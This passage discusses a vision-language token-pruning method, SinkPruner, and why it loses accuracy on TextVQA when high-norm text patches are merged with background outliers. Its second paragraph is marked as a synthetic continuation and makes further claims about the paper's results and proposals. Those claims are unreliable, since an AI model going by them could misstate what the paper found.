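The two rules conflict most directly on text in photographs. On LLaVA-NeXT, which divides a large picture into tiles, *SinkPruner* led the other methods on two benchmarks but not on TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the scene. With 320 tokens, it retained 89.0% of the original score on TextVQA, while the best competitor retained 93.9%. The paper suggests that small patches of lettering can also have high norms, so the rule merges them with the background outliers.

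That would fit the high norms on print in TabFlash, but SinkPruner doesn't check the norms of the lettering. The paper also links the problem to tiling, but its method still trails three others on TextVQA in LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't use tiles, when each keeps 128 tokens. For future work, the paper proposes keeping high-norm patches that contain many edges, which would distinguish lettering from plain sky.
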